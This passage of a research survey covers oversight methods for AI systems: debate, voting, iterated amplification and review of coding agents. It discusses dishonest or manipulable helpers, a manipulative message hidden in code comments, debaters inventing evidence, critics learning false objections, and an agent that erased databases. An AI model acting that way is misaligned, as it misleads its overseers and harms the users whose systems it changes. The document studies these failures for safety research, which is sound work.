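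2. If Alice's and Bob's hashes differ, the referee asks both for the hash at the halfway point. If those match, the dispute concerns the second half of the run. Otherwise it concerns the first half.
3. The referee keeps halving the disputed stretch. For a program of a million steps, about 20 rounds leave a single step, with the two servers agreeing on the state before it and disagreeing on the state after it.
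4. The referee asks Alice for the few memory entries that this step reads or writes, along with other hashes that prove the entries belong to the agreed state. In a memory of a billion entries, each proof takes about 30 hashes.
5. The referee runs the step and calculates the new hash. If it matches the one Alice gave, she wins. If not, Bob does.

An honest server's hashes are all correct, so the state it agreed on before the disputed step is correct. Running the step must then produce the hash it gave for the state afterward. *A scalable verification solution for blockchains* (2019) shortens the search for the disputed step by comparing several points per round. With ten points per round, searching a million steps takes six rounds.

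When more than two servers disagree, the referee can settle the disputes in pairs, and an honest server wins every dispute it is in. Suppose each of three servers has an independent 80% chance of being honest. At least one is honest 99.2% of the time, so the referee gets the right answer at least that often. A majority vote is guaranteed to be right only if at least two servers are honest, which happens 89.6% of the time. If the servers are all honest or all dishonest together, as copies of one model might be, both figures are 80%.

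Extra participants also create extra work. If anyone can join, one dishonest party can submit false results under many names. If each claim needs its own dispute, a thousand false claims take about a thousand disputes. Nehab and Teixeira propose a tournament in which the honest party's effort during the dispute grows with the logarithm of the number of opponents, so a thousand opponents would take about ten rounds, but every participant does more work before the dispute begins. In an AI debate, a developer who lets many critics object would need a similar way to keep false objections from using up the judge's time.

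The number of servers behind a claim makes no difference here, because the referee checks the last step itself. This requires every server to run the same deterministic program from the same starting state, so that honest servers always agree. The referee must also be able to run any single step correctly.

Few questions people would bring to an AI debate meet these conditions. Two careful reviewers of the same medical study may reason in different orders and disagree about whether a flaw matters, so there may be no point up to which they agree completely. A language model's run could qualify if the servers fixed its random choices and the details of its arithmetic. The referee would then know what the model had produced, but not whether that output was true. *Refereed Learning* (2025) studies two provers who help a weak verifier assess a model it can only query, and notes that the known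 delegation protocols do not seem directly applicable in that setting.

### When the participants vote

Most experiments with three or more debating models use peer discussion, where the models vote on the answer and there is no separate judge.

In *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, Wu, Li and Li (2025) gave teams of three models logic puzzles about knights who always tell the truth, knaves who always lie, and spies who may do either. The models proposed a role for each character, discussed the characters one at a time, and voted, with GPT-5 breaking ties. After discussion, the share of puzzles they solved completely rose from 17% to 69% with four characters, and from 3% to 36% with eight. Some of the gain may have come from thinking again, because the experiment had no comparison in which the models reconsidered their answers without discussion.

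In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) compared three ways for teams of ten copies of a small model to revise their answers. The teams worked on arithmetic problems with unusually large numbers (GSM-Hard) and difficult exam questions (MMLU-Hard). Each copy answered once, then revised its answer twice. In one condition it read the other nine copies' reasoning, in another it saw only its own previous answer, and in a third it read reasoning about unrelated problems. All three conditions ended with a vote.

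| Model and task | Discussion | Revising alone | Reading unrelated reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, arithmetic | 58.8% | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| Ministral-3-8B, arithmetic | 20.7% | 48.3% | 31.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, arithmetic | 39.3% | 41.0% | 40.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, exam questions | 60.7% | 66.7% | 65.0% |
| Ministral-3-8B, exam questions | 62.0% | 65.3% | 65.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, exam questions | 45.0% | 47.7% | 43.7% |

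Discussion never scored highest, although the differences for Llama were not significant. It also used 2.2 to 3.4 times as many tokens as revising alone. On the arithmetic problems, Qwen succeeded only 25.6% of the time with a single attempt, so comparing discussion with one attempt would have made discussion seem responsible for a gain that the models could have achieved without it.

The experiment may understate how much discussion can help, because Bertalanič and Fortuna cut each peer's reasoning to 140 tokens (about a hundred words) to save space, and the models may often have read incomplete arguments. However, reducing the number of peers from nine to two did not help. Discussion never beat revising alone at any group size they tried, and on the arithmetic problems Qwen adopted the most common peer answer 69.4% of the time with two peers and 73.4% with nine.

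The pressure to conform can be strong even in small groups. Wu and colleagues found that when Gemini 2.5 Flash began a round in a wrong majority, it ended the round with the right answer 34.4% of the time. The weaker Flash-Lite, in one team, did so only 3.6% of the time. Models that began in a correct majority kept the right answer more than 97% of the time. Teams rarely reversed a wrong majority, but these reversals had the strongest positive association with a team's final accuracy.

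A group that talks can become more unanimous without becoming much more accurate. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) had three copies of the same model discuss their answers for three rounds, and compared them with a control group that revised alone for the same number of rounds. Accuracy after discussion was 1.2 points higher than a vote on the initial answers for Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-E4B. For Llama-3.1-8B, the gain was 0.5 points, which may be chance. Unanimous wrong answers were 3.1 to 7.4 points more common after discussion than in the control group.

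Batra and colleagues describe the vote as using equal computation, but it used less, because it counted only the answers from before the discussion. The accuracy gains for Qwen and Gemma over the control group were inconclusive. Llama, a small model, did better with discussion because revising alone made it less accurate.

A wrong answer does the same damage whether the vote is three to none or two to one, but a split vote gives the developer a reason to check the answer. On questions where the copies had initially disagreed, 94% to 99% of the groups that discussed were unanimous after twelve rounds, compared with about 36% of the groups that did not. By the formula for correlated panels, the three discussing copies counted as only 1.02 to 1.07 independent voters, which implies a correlation of at least 0.9 between their errors. The copies that worked alone counted as 1.70 to 2.10 independent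 voters.

Telling the members to argue harder may not solve this. Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, had committees of two or three newer models discuss opinion questions under friendly, neutral or hostile instructions. Members reported strong agreement in 71% to 96% of replies under friendly instructions and in 10% to 19% under hostile ones. Yet more than 90% of final choices matched the initial ones. These questions have no correct answers, so keeping an opinion is not a mistake, and many members may have agreed from the start. Still, the result means that heated disagreement in a transcript is poor evidence that anyone reconsidered.

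### More members and different members

Larger groups seem to do slightly better, though the evidence is weak. In *M3MAD-Bench* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026), group discussions of competition mathematics questions were 53.4% accurate with two members, 55.8% with three, 53.4% with four, 57.0% with five and 56.6% with six. On mathematics questions with images, accuracy rose from 66.6% with two members to 70.2% with six, but was 66.4% with five. Each figure comes from 500 questions and has a margin of error of about four points, so chance could explain either rise.

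The benchmark also includes independent votes among five answers from the same models. These scored 56.8% on the competition problems and 67.0% on the questions with images, almost the same as the five-member discussions. Any benefit from a larger group may therefore come from having more answers to count.

Wu and colleagues found that larger teams tended to be more accurate. However, they enlarged a team from three models to four by adding their strongest model, so the gain may have come from that model's ability. Teams of strong models beat teams of weak ones at every difficulty level, and changing the order or length of the discussion made little difference.

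Mixing models helped modestly. Li, Duan and colleagues found that in the ordinary discussion format on text questions, mixed teams were right 72.9% of the time. This matched the best team made up of copies of a single model and was well above the worst such team, which was right 63.6% of the time. A developer who doesn't know which model is best might still prefer a mixed team because it avoids the risk of choosing the worst team of copies.

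### What could carry over to a judge

Some of these failures come from counting votes. In the Ministral arithmetic test, at least one of the ten copies had the right answer on 53.0% of problems, but the vote chose it on only 20.7%. A judge could accept a correct answer that the majority rejected, but this would recover at most the 32-point difference, and only if the judge identified the right answer every time. In a sample of 100 failed discussions, Li, Duan and colleagues attributed 17% to a correct answer that the final selection missed. They attributed 65% to members reinforcing one another's errors, which a judge would find harder to correct because the right answer may never come up.

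Models can influence one another without a vote, so critics who talk before they report to a judge could also be affected. When Qwen changed its answer after reading its peers' responses, Batra and colleagues could recover the new answer 65% of the time before Qwen had written any reasoning of its own, compared with 22% when it changed its answer while working alone. A critic that joins another's objection and then explains why may therefore add no independent check, and a judge could easily mistake the two critics' explanations for separate findings.

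Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, give some reason to choose critics from different model families. They asked pairs of models whether another model's answer contained a mistake. A judge who always sided with the correct model when the two disagreed would make 18% to 77% fewer errors than the better model alone, though a real judge will achieve only part of this reduction. When the two models sought consensus, they performed close to the average of the pair. When they competed before a judge, the result was well below the better model's in most pairs, because debaters made overconfident claims and invented evidence.

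Chen and colleagues recommend asking debaters to cooperate instead, by supplying missing evidence and conceding good points. This gave better results in their tests. Their theoretical argument for it is less convincing, because it compares the worst equilibrium of competitive debate with the best equilibrium of the alternatives. It also assumes that cooperative debaters aim to inform the judge about the truth. A developer can write that goal into a prompt, but cannot reward it in training without some way of knowing the truth.

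None of these experiments adds a third competing debater to a two-sided debate with a weaker judge. The closest evidence comes from the follow-up to Arcadia Alignment's experiment, where averaging over several critiques produced a gain. One model wrote those critiques separately, so the gain did not require discussion among critics.

### Independent checks or a shared discussion

Suppose a developer has 100 programs, 80 correct and 20 with bugs. Each critic finds a bug in a buggy program 60% of the time and raises a false objection to a correct one 10% of the time. The table compares one critic with three who work separately and make independent errors, under two different judges. The first judge tests every objection, for example by running the program on an input the critic supplies, and never gets the test wrong. The second believes every objection.

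| | Buggy programs with a real objection | Correct programs with a false objection | Accuracy if the judge tests objections | Accuracy if the judge believes them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One critic | 12 of 20 | 8 of 80 | 92% | 84% |
| Three separate critics | About 19 of 20 | About 22 of 80 | 99% | 77% |

The same two critics can thus raise or lower accuracy, depending on the judge. If the judge can settle the disputed point, one participant who finds the error is enough, as in refereed delegation. Otherwise, each new critic is another source of false objections. Real critics will also share some blind spots, so three of them will find fewer bugs than the table shows.

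If three critics talk first and come to share one opinion, the developer pays for three but gets roughly the benefit of one. When one critic could check the answer alone, it is better for each critic to write down a verdict and a specific objection before seeing the other critics' work. The judge can then test the objections, and a developer who trains the critics can reward each one for its own dispute with the proposer.

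Discussion between critics is more useful when no single critic has all the relevant information. If one has read a program's specification and another has read its code, they may find a bug only by comparing what they read. The developer can still collect each critic's verdict before the discussion, so that later reviewers can see which critics changed their verdicts and after which argument.

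## Amplification when the human or a helper is replaced

Amplification also gives each participant only part of a problem, but it assigns nobody to attack the answers. The method replaces the helpers with a new model in every round of training, and a model usually stands in for the human as well.

### How the training works

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, call their version iterated amplification. Write H for the human overseer and X for the model in training. Suppose H wants to know where a card ends up after 32 repeats of the same shuffle. H asks one copy of X where the card will be after 16 repeats, then asks another copy where a card starting from that position will be after 16 more. Four processes run at the same time:

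1. H answers sample questions in this way, and the training program records which subquestions H asks and how H combines the replies.
2. A second model, H′, learns to predict those decisions.
3. H′ takes H's place and answers many more questions with the help of copies of X.
4. X learns to give the same final answers directly, without splitting the question.

X answers at random at first, so it can learn only what H can work out alone, such as the result of two or three shuffles. Once X has learned these, H can use X's answers to work out longer sequences, which X then learns. After training, the developer keeps X and discards the splitting procedure.

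Christiano and colleagues tested this on five kinds of puzzle, with a hand-written algorithm in place of H. X learned almost as quickly as a model trained on the correct answers. It needed 6,000 to 24,000 examples of how to split a question, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. The researchers used an average of recent versions of X as the helpers, because early tests suggested this was more stable than always using the latest version.

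The experiment shows that a model can repeatedly replace its own helpers without training breaking down. But the hand-written algorithm always split the questions and looked up basic facts correctly, and no helper gave deliberately misleading answers.

### What a replacement has to preserve

H′ learns from how the human handles replies from the current X. Those replies change as X changes, so Christiano and colleagues keep retraining H′. If a developer later used a different model as the helper, H′ would receive replies unlike those it had learned to handle. A person might notice that two replies were incompatible and ask again, but H′ might combine them.

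The new X must also answer the subquestions well, so the training questions have to include them. It must remain honest and willing to accept correction, which Christiano calls being corrigible, because its answers will help train the next version.

Ordinary tests may not reveal whether the model has kept this last property. In the 2018 post *Prize for probable problems*, Christiano offered $10,000 for the best evidence that his approach would fail. One commenter argued that a model's alignment depends heavily on what it does in extreme situations, which are hard to test, so even the first replacement might lose alignment. Christiano replied that the model mainly had to stay corrigible in those situations. He thought this was probably possible but was far from certain.

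One response is to inspect the model whenever it changes. Hubinger's *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a variant where the human inspects the model with help from copies of it. The copies may help the human notice things they would miss alone, but a dishonest model would be helping to inspect itself.

### How errors spread through a tree

Suppose the overseer splits a question into three parts, helpers split each part into three more, and so on for four levels of splitting. The tree has 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 121 nodes, each an answer from a helper or the overseer. If each node is right 99% of the time, errors are independent and every node has to be right, the final answer is right with probability 0.99^121, or about 30%.

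Suppose three helpers answer a yes-or-no question at each node and the majority wins. If their errors are independent, the calculation used for a panel of judges gives about a 0.03% chance of a wrong majority at each node, and the whole tree is right about 96% of the time. This large gain depends on choosing helpers whose errors are in fact independent.

| Helpers at each node | Chance that a node is wrong | Chance that the whole tree is right |
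|---|---|---|
| One | 1% | 30% |
| Three with independent errors | 0.03% | 96% |
| Three that share a tenth of their errors | 0.12% | 86% |
| Three copies with the same fault | 1% | 30% |
| Two honest helpers and one that always votes for the wrong answer | 2% | 9% |

If one of the three helpers at every node is dishonest, the vote is right only when both honest helpers are right. Voting is then worse than using a single honest helper.

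Errors can also be correlated between nodes, which has the opposite effect. *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026) multiplies accuracies in the same way for a five-step tax decision, but only as a baseline, because success at one step may depend on success at another. If all 121 nodes failed together on the same 1% of questions, the tree would be right 99% of the time. Shared errors can therefore raise the share of trees with no errors, although they are harmful when helpers vote on one answer.

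Many questions can also be answered correctly even if some nodes are wrong. Christiano and colleagues give the example of comparing two designs for a city's transit system, where helpers estimate costs, travel times and the needs of different riders. A wrong estimate for one route may not change which design is judged better.

A developer could also check each part before using it. *Maestro Order* (2026), which describes software for coordinating models, recommends splitting a task only when each part can be verified separately. However, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) point out in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* that every added check gives a true claim another chance to fail.

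### Unreliable helpers

Christiano uses the term "reliability amplification" for the problem of combining helpers into a more dependable group. CeSIA, a French AI safety center, illustrates the need for it with a model that misbehaves 1% of the time. If a task combines ten of the model's decisions and any failure ruins the result, the task fails 9.6% of the time.

The failure rate can grow or shrink over repeated rounds, depending on where it starts. Suppose that in each round, three independent helpers vote on every decision, ten decisions make up one task, and the next model learns to do the whole task as a single decision. A 1% failure rate then falls to 0.3% after one round and 0.03% after two, while a 5% rate rises to 7% and then 13%. The threshold between the two outcomes is a little above 3%, so voting can make the process safe only if the first helpers are fairly reliable.

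Real decisions usually have more than one right answer, so Christiano suggested in 2016 that three copies of a model discuss a decision, each propose an action, and each approve any proposals it finds acceptable. The proposal with the most approvals wins. This requires honest copies to recognize good proposals better than chance. In a long task, they must also agree on a plan that any of them could continue. Otherwise the group depends on the member whose plan it chose.

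The members must also be about equally capable. If a developer replaces one of three helpers with a much stronger model that turns out to be dishonest, that model might propose something whose harm the other two cannot detect. A vote then gives little protection, even if the other two are honest.

### Helpers that an argument can turn

Voting also fails when the same input misleads every helper. In *universality and security amplification*, Christiano defines an attack as a series of messages that makes a helper stop cooperating, such as a clever argument for sabotaging the work. If ten copies of the helper read the argument, all ten will stop cooperating. Security amplification is the problem of building a group that is harder to attack than any of its members.

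His solution is to keep each helper from seeing the whole input. Suppose someone hides a manipulative message in the comments of a program. A helper that reads the whole file might follow it, but a helper that sees only one line, or only another helper's summary of that line, may never see enough of the message for it to work.

To make this precise, Christiano measures a question's complexity as

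k(Q) = −log μ(Q)

where μ(Q) is the probability that a well-meaning person generating questions at random would produce Q. A question with a one in 1,024 chance has a complexity of 10 bits. Simple subquestions such as "When did this happen?" come up while answering many different questions, so they are more probable and less complex. If every split produces less complex questions, and the questions that remain at the end are simpler than the simplest attack, no helper should ever see an attack.

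The argument has five requirements: a way of splitting questions, a suitable measure of complexity, proof that splitting makes questions simpler, safe behavior on the simplest questions, and a group that cooperates whenever its members do. Christiano says his measure of complexity is not the right one. He thinks safe behavior on the simplest questions can be tested. He estimates that ten people could try about two million questions a year, and that deliberately searching for attacks would make this equivalent to trying many more. He would feel safe relying on there being no attack among 100 million questions, but not among 10^30. Nobody knows how many different simple questions a useful system would need.

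The requirement that cooperative members form a cooperative group is also hard to meet. Suppose one helper answers "What does the user want?" and another answers "What action would best achieve that?" Both may answer sincerely, but if the first is mistaken, the group may pursue the wrong goal without asking the user. Christiano concludes that the overseer must not only behave sensibly but also know which combinations of questions to avoid.

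Eric Langlois won part of the 2018 prize for a related objection. He argued that a system flexible enough to answer general questions can probably be made to run any program, so an attacker could write an input that makes the group carry out a harmful computation while each helper performs a harmless step. William Saunders added that helpers who see less of the input may be less able to notice this. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) similarly argues that when a neural network's computation is broken into pieces, each piece must be harmless by itself and unable to coordinate with the others.

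Splitting questions also sacrifices some abilities. A person who translates well by reading a whole sentence may translate badly one word at a time. Christiano accepts this loss but hopes the group can learn to compensate by consulting outside sources, including human experts. In a critique published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Eliezer Yudkowsky objects that answers like these solve one difficulty by making another worse. He saw no single set of choices that would make the whole scheme work. The trade-off between small, safe questions and useful abilities illustrates his concern, and neither side has settled it by experiment.

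### Where a dishonest participant does damage

In debate, an opponent has a reason to look for a lie. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a debater who reviews a large change to a program and claims that one function returns a wrong value. The proposer traces the function, the reviewer disputes what a library function does, and the proposer cites the library's documentation. The reviewer replies that the documentation describes a different version from the one in use, so the judge only has to check the version number.

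In amplification, the overseer might ask a helper what the library function does and get the same wrong answer. Unless that answer conflicts with another one, the overseer has little reason to ask about versions, and no helper is rewarded for finding the error. The error goes into the next answer up the tree, and if H′ is in charge, X learns it too.

Christiano and colleagues regard the lack of competition as an advantage, because developers don't have to manage conflicting incentives when every copy has learned only to answer the question it receives. This is a benefit when the helpers are honest, because they have no reason to raise false objections, unlike the critics at Google DeepMind, which learned to do so. But the benefit disappears if training has failed to make X honest, or if a developer brings in a helper with different training.

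Debate loses its advantage when the opponent cannot find the lie, as with obfuscated arguments, or shares the liar's goal.

### Experiments on splitting tasks

Few experiments from 2025 and 2026 test decomposition with faulty or swapped helpers. Most measure honest mistakes.

The largest success is by Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. Their task was a version of the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Each call to a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, chose one move, and the system sampled answers until one was ahead by three votes. If a helper is right with probability p and always makes the same mistake when wrong, a lead of k votes selects the right move with probability

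1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

If the helper were right 99% of the time on each step, the system would finish the puzzle without an error 34% of the time when an answer needs a lead of three votes, and 99% of the time when it needs a lead of four. GPT-4.1 mini was more accurate than that, and the system made no errors with a lead of three. However, if a replacement helper were right only 40% of the time on some step, voting with a lead of three would lower the accuracy on that step to 23%.

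Meyerson and colleagues also found that some errors were correlated. The first two votes were both wrong on more steps than expected, and one step took 18 rounds to settle. Discarding very long or badly formatted answers reduced the correlation. Their result is strong evidence that voting can correct random mistakes, but they gave the helpers a correct strategy, and none was dishonest.

*SheetMind* (2025) tests a spreadsheet-editing system with and without the agent that splits up the work. The agent made no significant difference to overall success. However, 24% of tasks ended in a plausible but wrong spreadsheet when the agent was included, compared with 35% when it was removed. With the agent, more of the failures were obvious, such as a task that never finished. A user can respond to an obvious failure, so the agent may be worth keeping even if it solves few additional tasks.

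Splitting a task can also lose information even when every helper is honest. Rong He (2026), in *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield*, estimates that a system with two levels of agents retains 54% as many findings as a single agent, and a system with three levels retains 29%. The estimate includes losses from what agents leave out of their summaries and from misunderstood instructions, which affect about one in sixteen handoffs. It probably overstates the loss, because it counts a search result as lost if the agent's next message doesn't mention it, and some of those results were presumably irrelevant.

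People also have trouble with small pieces. Zhang and colleagues describe a 2020 experiment by Saunders and others in which each human judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges could flag some invalid arguments, but their opinions of individual steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to replacing a helper. GPT-5-mini split each question into parts, answered them and rated its confidence in each answer. A person replaced any answer rated below 0.8, and the model then combined the answers. The researchers used 191 questions on which the model had been least confident.

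Compared with people working unaided, this method raised accuracy by 25 percentage points on questions about long texts, 10 points on factual questions that required searching, and 18 points on the expert questions in Humanity's Last Exam. The samples were small, and the 18-point gain amounts to no more than about three questions. The method also relies on the model to identify when it needs help, but Xu and colleagues found that its confidence was similar whether it was right or wrong.

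On three tests of detecting deception, replacing the model's least confident answers with human ones did not improve results. Xu and colleagues suspect that the model had split the questions badly, asking people about the topic of a conversation rather than whether anyone in it was being deceptive.

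## Checking software agents

A software agent is a model that carries out a task on a computer by reading and editing files, running commands, and using the results to choose its next step. As in amplification, a mistake at one step can spoil every later step that depends on it. An agent's mistake also changes files, databases or outside services, and those changes remain after the agent reports that it has finished.

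The main debate experiments tested single answers rather than sequences of actions. In the studies from 2023 to 2026, the judge ruled on a multiple-choice option, a mathematical solution, a puzzle grid or one short program. Most evidence about agents comes from research on code review, where a second model comments on or rewrites the first model's work, and the first model usually gets no chance to reply.

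### One coding task

Suppose the function that returned 0 for the daily profits −3, −1, −2 is in a shop's repository, which holds its code and the history of changes to it. A developer asks an agent to correct the function. The agent, as proposer, finds the starting value of zero and changes it. It adds a test with the all-negative list, runs all the tests, deletes the records the tests left in a database, and reports that the work is complete.

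A critic reads the request, the changed lines and the log of commands. It objects that the shop's bonus program relied on getting 0 after a week of losses and will now deduct money from the staff. The judge reads both accounts and decides whether to accept the work.

The judge reads a transcript and cannot see the state of the system. A log may contain a command to edit a file without showing whether the edit went through. In *Soei*, Khan and Kumar K S (2026) examined 45 sessions in which one developer worked with coding agents. Of the 3,548 edits the agents requested, 40 never succeeded, or nearly one per session. The deletion in the shop's database is even harder to check, because a line reporting success does not show whether the agent also deleted real sales records.

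The transcript may also be too long to read. In the same sessions, a tool that loaded at most 2 MiB of each transcript, about two million characters, would have missed 48% of the recorded data. In theory, debaters can handle a long transcript by narrowing their dispute to one step, as protocols for outsourced computing do by comparing hashes of the machine's state. For code, the judge can do something similar by restoring saved versions from the repository's history, but that history doesn't include snapshots of a database or an outside service.

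Passing tests do not show that the agent left everything else alone. In the example, the tests cover the corrected function but not the bonus program. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) measured how often coding agents break code that already works. They gave ten agents chains of 20 requests, in which each request built on the code the agent had left after the previous one. Hidden tests checked the work after every request, but the agents never saw the results. In 23% to 43% of attempts, depending on the model, the agent broke a test that had previously passed. Nine of the ten models failed most often by breaking behavior unrelated to the request.

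These mistakes accumulate. The agents completed about 95% of requests when they took them one at a time. At that rate, 20 independent requests would all succeed 36% of the time, and the agents finished 39% of chains without missing a request or breaking a passing test. They repaired some of their mistakes, so 51% of chains passed every test at the end. After an unnoticed mistake, the next request failed about twice as often. This was partly because the requests after a mistake were harder, but the same requests failed 9 to 19 percentage points less often when the agents started from the developers' own code.

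Finally, some actions cannot be undone. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) cites cases of deleted files and of an agent from the company Replit that erased databases. In their debate safety case, Buhl and colleagues first assume that single errors are tolerable, but a single error by an agent with access to a live database may do serious harm. The judge has to rule on an irreversible command before it runs, when neither debater can point to its result. Testing the deletion on a copy of the database would give the debaters a result to examine.

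### Turning an objection into a test

A judge that can run code does not have to take the critic's word. In the shop example, the check could go as follows.

1. The critic supplies an input (a week of losses), the output it expects (a bonus of 0), and the line of the shop's rules that requires this output.
2. The judge makes two copies of the repository, one from before the agent's work and one from after it.
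3. The judge runs the bonus program on the input in both copies.
4. If the first copy returns 0 and the second returns −1, the agent's change caused the difference.
5. The judge reads the shop's rules and decides whether 0 is the right output.

This check stops a dishonest critic from inventing a failure. It also has the judge verify the critic's objection, which is half of the condition that Elasky and colleagues proposed for a useful critic. The other half still depends on the critic, because the tests reveal nothing about a week of losses unless someone thinks to try one.

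The judge still has to decide what the right output is, and models often get this wrong. Cuadron and Gupta had four models write sets of tests from the request alone, then ran the tests on correct code by the original developers. The code passed only 30% to 56% of the sets. One bad test is enough to make correct code fail a whole set, so the individual tests were presumably more reliable, but a judge that treated every failed test as proof of a bug would still reject a lot of good work.

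When a test is right, telling the agent about the failure helps it repair the mistake. Cuadron and Gupta sent agents the bare message "verification failed" after each failed request and allowed one repair. The average share of completed chains rose from 51% to 59%. They give two different ranges for the share of mistakes that one such message repaired, a tenth to a third in one passage and a third to a half in another. In tests with two of the models, naming the failing tests once helped about as much as three rounds of the bare message. But the repairs also raised, by 3 to 9 percentage points, the share of chains in which an agent broke a passing test.

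The researchers also simulated a checker that raises false alarms. Rejecting a tenth of the correct work lowered chain completion by at most 2 points, because the agents nearly always left working code working. Rejecting half of it canceled most of the benefit of checking. A checker can therefore raise some false alarms without doing much harm, at least when they are random and the agent is good at recognizing when nothing is wrong.

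An earlier experiment gave a tool to the debaters but not to the judge. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, used 100 school mathematics questions, each with a right answer and a plausible wrong one. Some of the debaters had a calculator. The judge, GPT-4o mini, had none. The benchmark measures how much more a model earns by arguing for the right answer than for the wrong one:

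agent score difference = log(p₁) − log(p₂)

p₁ is the probability that the judge gives the right answer after the model argues for it, and p₂ is the probability that the judge gives the wrong answer after the model argues for that one. If p₁ is 0.8 and p₂ is 0.6, the difference between their natural logarithms is 0.29. Unlike judge accuracy, this measure does not reward a judge for believing a model that happens to be honest.

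The reported results use a version of the score based on squared errors, which runs from −2 to 2. Debate scored between 1.37 and 1.42, the judge alone 1.24, and consultancy between 0.28 and 0.37. The scores for simultaneous debate and the judge alone can be converted into the average probability the judge assigned to the right answer, which was about 85% with debate and 81% without. Most of the gap between debate and consultancy therefore comes from consultancy scoring far below the judge alone.

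The experiment provides little evidence about the effect of tools. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues do not report the calculator's effect separately. They also based the wrong answers on conceptual mistakes, because the debaters could easily catch arithmetic ones, so a calculator could seldom settle a dispute. A more useful experiment would give the same judge the same objections with and without the ability to test them, but nobody appears to have run one.

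### Models that review other models' code

Developers increasingly have one model write code and another review it. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested each arrangement of Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 as writer and reviewer on 116 programming problems. The reviewer read the problem and the first model's program, then submitted either that program or a corrected one. It could not run code. The table gives the share of final programs that passed hidden tests, how many programs the reviewer fixed, and how many it broke.

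| Writer | No review | Claude reviews | GPT-5.5 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% (3 fixed, 3 broken) | 82.8% (3 fixed, 13 broken) |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% (26 fixed, 5 broken) | 84.5% (21 fixed, 6 broken) |

The same reviewer can help one writer and harm another. GPT-5.5 improved its own programs but made Claude's worse, as one might expect when a weaker model corrects a stronger one. Xiang and colleagues cite Olausson and others, who found the largest gains when a stronger model repaired a weaker model's code. The best cross-model result was no better than Claude writing the program alone, which cost about half as much.

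In this setup nobody judged the reviewer's corrections. If a judge had accepted every real fix and rejected every harmful change, both writers would have reached 109 correct programs out of 116, or 94%, under either reviewer's best result. Claude would have gained three correct programs instead of losing ten. One way to get closer to that limit would be to require the reviewer to supply an input on which the original program fails.

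A reviewer from another model family may notice different errors. Song (2026, *When Does a Second Model Help?*) planted 150 errors in 30 samples (code, tutorials and presentation scripts) logged as written by Claude Opus 4.6. One review by Claude in a fresh session plus one by a different model found 56.7% of the errors, compared with 42.7% for two reviews by Claude. But this combination did not significantly outperform two reviews by GPT-5.4, the strongest outside model, so the gain could come from GPT-5.4's ability rather than its independence. A cheaper outside model did no better than Claude reviewing its own work.

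Cuadron and Gupta found a more specific reason to avoid self-review. The three GPT models they tested accepted 68% to 82% of their own wrong implementations, but 37% to 52% of those by other models. They also rejected fewer of their own correct implementations than of other models'. The models may have accepted work more readily when it resembled what they would have written, without being any better at judging it.

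A developer who sends full transcripts to a critic model from another company may also share passwords or access keys. Khan and Kumar K S found text that looked like these in 16 of their 45 sessions.

### How good the reviewers are

Two recent benchmarks seem to disagree about how well models review code. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, collected code changes with bugs that people later confirmed. On 1,000 changes from public repositories, the best reviewer, based on Claude Opus 5, identified the known bug among its top five comments 71.9% of the time. Cuadron and Gupta had ten models judge whether finished implementations were correct. Half of the implementations were incorrect, and the models judged correctly 53% of the time.

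The tasks differed enough to explain much of this gap. Every change in the benchmark by Yang and colleagues contained a bug, and reviewers lost no points for false objections among their five comments. Cuadron and Gupta required a single verdict and included correct work. Their wrong implementations were also probably harder to recognize, because the agents that wrote them had tested them and judged them finished. A developer could therefore get a useful list of possible bugs from a model that is nearly useless for deciding whether to accept the work. Such a list is most useful to a judge who can test its items.

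Reviewers did worse on large changes and on bugs that required understanding distant parts of the code. Their scores fell by as much as 25.5% on a company's private repositories. Yang and colleagues attribute part of that drop to bugs that a reader could not identify from the changed lines alone. Another possible reason is that the models had seen some of the public code in training.

The reviewers could run code in an isolated copy of the repository, but the one based on Claude Opus 5 did so in only 9.7% of its turns. Some reviewers relied on misleading code comments or change descriptions. Instructing a reviewer to do more exploration improved bug detection by 5.8% and cost 10% more, while using several agents improved it by 4.7% at more than five times the cost.

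The reviewers in Cuadron and Gupta's study ran tests in nearly every case, but this helped little. Depending on the model, their tests passed the correct version and failed the wrong one for only about 2% to 13% of pairs. A reviewer that misunderstands the request in the same way as the agent will write tests that confirm the mistake.

### What developers check in practice

In everyday use, the developer often takes the judge's role. Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also work. The developers described four kinds of oversight. Before a task, they set limits, such as a list of things the agent must not delete. They planned the work with the agent and split it into small pieces. They could watch the agent work but rarely did. They also reviewed the finished work, which they discussed more than the other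 three.

Reading all the code took too long, so they relied on shortcuts:

- They checked the agent's plan and assumed that the agent had followed it.
- They treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed summaries and changed files for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent when they did not know the subject. One had released a feature in Go, a programming language he had not known a month earlier.

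One developer gave two different agents the same request and was more confident when their answers agreed. Like larger panels, this panel of two fails if the agents share an error. Developers also had to review everything again after each correction, because an agent asked to fix one line might change others.

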